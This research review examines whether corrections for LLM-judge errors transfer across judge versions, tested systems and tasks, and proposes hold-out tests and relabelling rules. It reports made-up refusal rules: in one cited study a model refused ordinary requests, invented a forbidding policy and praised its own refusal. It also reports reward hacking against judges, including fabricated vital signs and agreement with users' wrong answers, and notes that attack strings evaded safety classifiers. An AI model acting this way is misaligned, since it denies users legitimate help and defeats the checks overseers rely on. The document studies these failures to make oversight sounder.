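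Finding no difference in accuracy between two MiniMax releases used as judges does not show that a correction fitted to one suits the next. The test compares the number of items that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right. Two judges could make entirely different mistakes, with biases in opposite directions, and still be equally accurate.

Upgrades reduced some known biases but did not remove them. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax judge's. An analyst can reasonably expect a new judge to have the same kinds of bias as the old one, but has to measure the size of each bias again.

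A judge can also become less accurate when the responses it reads change, even if the judge itself stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges, using three methods on each of three language models, to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. After training on answers from weaker, generally older models, all nine did worse on answers from stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on the weaker models' answers by −3.3 to +2.1 points. The release dates of the two groups overlap, so the results show the effect of the models' strength more clearly than that of their age.

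Retraining therefore looks worthwhile, but a retrained judge needs a new correction. Nearly all of the judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Testers who check a judge only on questions from its training data may overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

### Optimising against the judge

Unlike the changes described so far, training a model to score well with a judge rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intends it.

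Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a simple model of this process. Training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta j}$, where $j$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of outputs are bad, but the judge scores them higher than good ones by $\gamma$. After training, their share is

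$$\frac{\epsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta\gamma = 5$, the share of bad outputs rises to 60% after training. A random sample of 300 outputs from before training would contain about three bad ones. If the judge labels them all safe, the average correction estimated from that sample would be one percentage point, but the correct value for the trained model would be 60 points.

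The researchers propose choosing the labelled outputs by envelope sampling, which starts from the outputs of a model trained against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. In one test, the judge scored medical notes partly on whether they recorded vital signs, so a model could raise its score by inventing them. The researchers used eight notes, labelled by a stronger language model rather than by physicians, to revise the judge's rubric, then trained the model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

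In another test, the judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary outputs left the error above 33%, while correcting it with 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

The direction of the resulting bias depends on who is optimising. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe, and a judge with no false alarms catches 90% of them. The developer trains away 95% of the failures the judge can detect and none of the others. The true rate is now 1.45%, but the judge flags only 0.45%, and its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 31%. An analyst who still uses the old sensitivity would estimate the true rate at 0.5%.

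Attackers who search for responses that a judge flags inflate their measured success, because the search also collects false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as several automated attacks progressed. A single judge could therefore understate the failure rate of a model trained against it while overstating the success of attacks tuned to it.

Adding a second judge may not reveal that a model has learned to exploit the first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges gave a score directly, most models eventually got nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from the large judge fell. When the small judges reasoned first,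 scores from the large judge rose as well, but one of these models had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and preferred the model's creative writing to a baseline's about 90% of the time.

According to theory reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation of a proxy still helps if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, but optimising harder can become useless or harmful if the errors are more common. A modest sample of ordinary outputs provides little evidence about either extreme. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that updating the judge with fresh human feedback slows the decline, but with smaller gains each round.

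### What a Gaussian process does far from its data

A Gaussian process correction gives no warning of any of these changes. Far from labelled conditions, it reverts to its prior, so its interval can be no wider than the prior allows. More labels from familiar conditions don't help, as in the simple machine example.

In the earlier worked example, the judge flagged 30% of responses in the unlabelled category, and the interval for the true rate was 14% to 53%. A discrepancy of +1.8, like one agent's in the international joint test, would put the true rate at 72%, well outside the interval, and nothing in the fitted model would indicate a problem.

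The distance measure can also narrow the interval without any evidence from the new system. With the Hamming distance used earlier, the discrepancies of two systems under otherwise identical conditions have a correlation of 0.61. Precise labels on one old system then reduce the variance for a new system to 63% of its prior value, and precise labels on very many old systems reduce it to 39%. This confidence is justified only if the new system resembles the old ones.

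### One family of systems, or a new one each time

Statisticians call systems exchangeable if nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. A hierarchical model expresses this by giving each system its own discrepancy, drawn from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If $K$ earlier systems have precisely measured discrepancies with average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\tau$, the 95% interval for the next one is

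$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-1}\,\hat\tau\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}},$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for having estimated $\tau$ from few systems.

Suppose five systems had discrepancies of −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1. The average is −0.3, the standard deviation is 0.27 and the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval for a sixth system runs from −1.13 to +0.53. If the judge flags 30% of its responses, the true rate could be from 12% to 42%. Using the interval for the family's average, 18% to 31%, for a single new system would ignore how much systems differ.

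The family is more useful when combined with new labels. Suppose 74 labels on the sixth system give a discrepancy of −0.80 with a variance of 0.10. The family's prediction has a variance of 0.09, so weighting the two by their precision gives −0.54 with a variance of 0.047. If the estimated spread is right, the old systems add about as much information as another 80 labels.

If the sixth system doesn't belong to the family, the old data pull its estimate in the wrong direction. An analyst who treats each system as new starts with a wide prior, which avoids this risk but requires about twice as many labels for the same precision. A compromise is to give the family distribution heavier tails, so that new labels can outweigh the old data when the two strongly disagree. Treating systems as exchangeable is hardest to defend when the developer has trained the new one against the judge.

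Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well corrections carry over between eight types of task, including maths, coding and summarisation. Each correction was a curve that turns a judge's stated confidence into a probability that an answer is correct. The table shows how often, in 448 transfers from one task to another, a correction gave worse probabilities than no correction.

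| Labels used to fit the curve | One-parameter curve | Two-parameter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from one other task | 13% | 34% |
| All the other tasks together | 17% | not tested |
| 16 from the new task | 9% | 12% |

Fitting a correction to 16 labels from the new task worked better than fitting it to 24 from an old one, although for the simpler curve the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The two-parameter curve transferred poorly to new tasks, probably because it can fit more of the old task's peculiarities. On average, fitting to pooled labels from the other tasks improved the probabilities almost as much as using 16 new labels, but it made them worse about twice as often.

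Afrin and Shihab also tried reweighting the old labels to match the new task. A classifier could usually tell the old task's questions from the new task's perfectly, so no old questions were similar enough to the new ones for reweighting to help. They prove that, without labels from the new task, any correction method can leave an error of at least 25 points.

### Biases that seem stable

The best argument for reusing a correction is that some errors come from the judge itself and recur whichever model's outputs it scores. In safety evaluation, the *UniSAFE* data support this most directly, since one constant for images and another for text removed most of Gemini's error across the tested models. A tester adding another model to that benchmark would have good reason to start from those constants.

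Some errors recur across judges. For some requests in the March 2026 audit, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Lists of difficult requests may therefore remain useful after a judge is retired.

Rankings may also hold under changes that invalidate a correction. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a harmfulness score taken from inside a language model. On familiar prompts, a fitted curve reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 4.5 to 0.9 percentage points. On a reworded English version, the same curve increased the gap from 4.1 to 17.1 points, even though the score could still rank prompts by harmfulness. In Japanese, the ranking reversed.

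None of this evidence comes from human red-team tests of successive versions of one product, where reusing a fitted correction would be most valuable and perhaps most likely to work.

### Hold-out tests and relabelling rules

To find out whether a correction carries over, testers should hold out whole groups of data. They fit the statistical model without one tested system, predict that system's human-measured failure rate, and repeat this for every system. They do the same for attack families, and also leave out a system and an attack family together. Holding out random responses is too easy a test, because the training data still contain other responses from the same system to the same attack.

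Pooled results can hide calibration errors on individual benchmarks. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates a detector that estimates the probability of alignment failures. With all benchmarks pooled, its probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Within a typical benchmark, the difference was 16.8 points, of which chance alone would produce about 7.4. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes validating a reliability score for safety judges on unseen judge families, policies and domains.

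The labels used to predict how well a correction will transfer must also be separate from those used to check the prediction. Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts how badly a correction will transfer. The correlation was 0.44 when the predictor and the outcome shared labels, but 0.25 when they did not.

Testers should then count how many held-out human rates fall inside their predicted intervals, which must allow for noise in the human labels. Testing only a few systems gives weak evidence about coverage. With eight systems, for example, even if every interval contains the observed rate, the true coverage could still be as low as 69%, since that result would then occur 5% of the time.

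Each new system also needs its own small random sample of human labels, including responses the judge cleared. It makes more sense to use these labels to correct the new system's rate directly, with the old systems as a prior, because such a sample can't prove that the old error rates still apply. With 100 labels, the standard error of the judge's specificity is about four points, so testers could easily miss the five-point drop that nearly doubled the estimated failure rate in the earlier example. Detecting that drop four times out of five would take about 430 safe responses. Afrin and Shihab's formal test for bad transfers was weaker still, catching only 13% of them with 1,024 labels.

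Testers should decide in advance what will trigger more labelling, or they may be tempted to relabel only when they dislike a result. A workable set of rules would be:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or threshold changes | Run the new judge on stored human-labelled responses and refit the correction |
| A new system arrives | Label a random sample of its responses |
| The developer has trained the system against this judge or a similar one | Discard the old error rates and label more of the responses the judge cleared |
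| A new attack family or language appears | Label a sample from it before applying any correction |
| The new sample's human rate falls outside the predicted interval | Stop pooling the system with earlier ones and label more of its responses |

An automatic alarm for changes in the judge's scores can supplement these rules. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that one such alarm detected 17 of 20 artificially introduced changes. But on one small set of attacks, added strings of text lowered a classifier's harm scores to about 0.01, similar to those of ordinary safe prompts. The alarm did not reliably detect those attacks with any classifier, so testers should keep labelling random samples even when the alarm does not go off.
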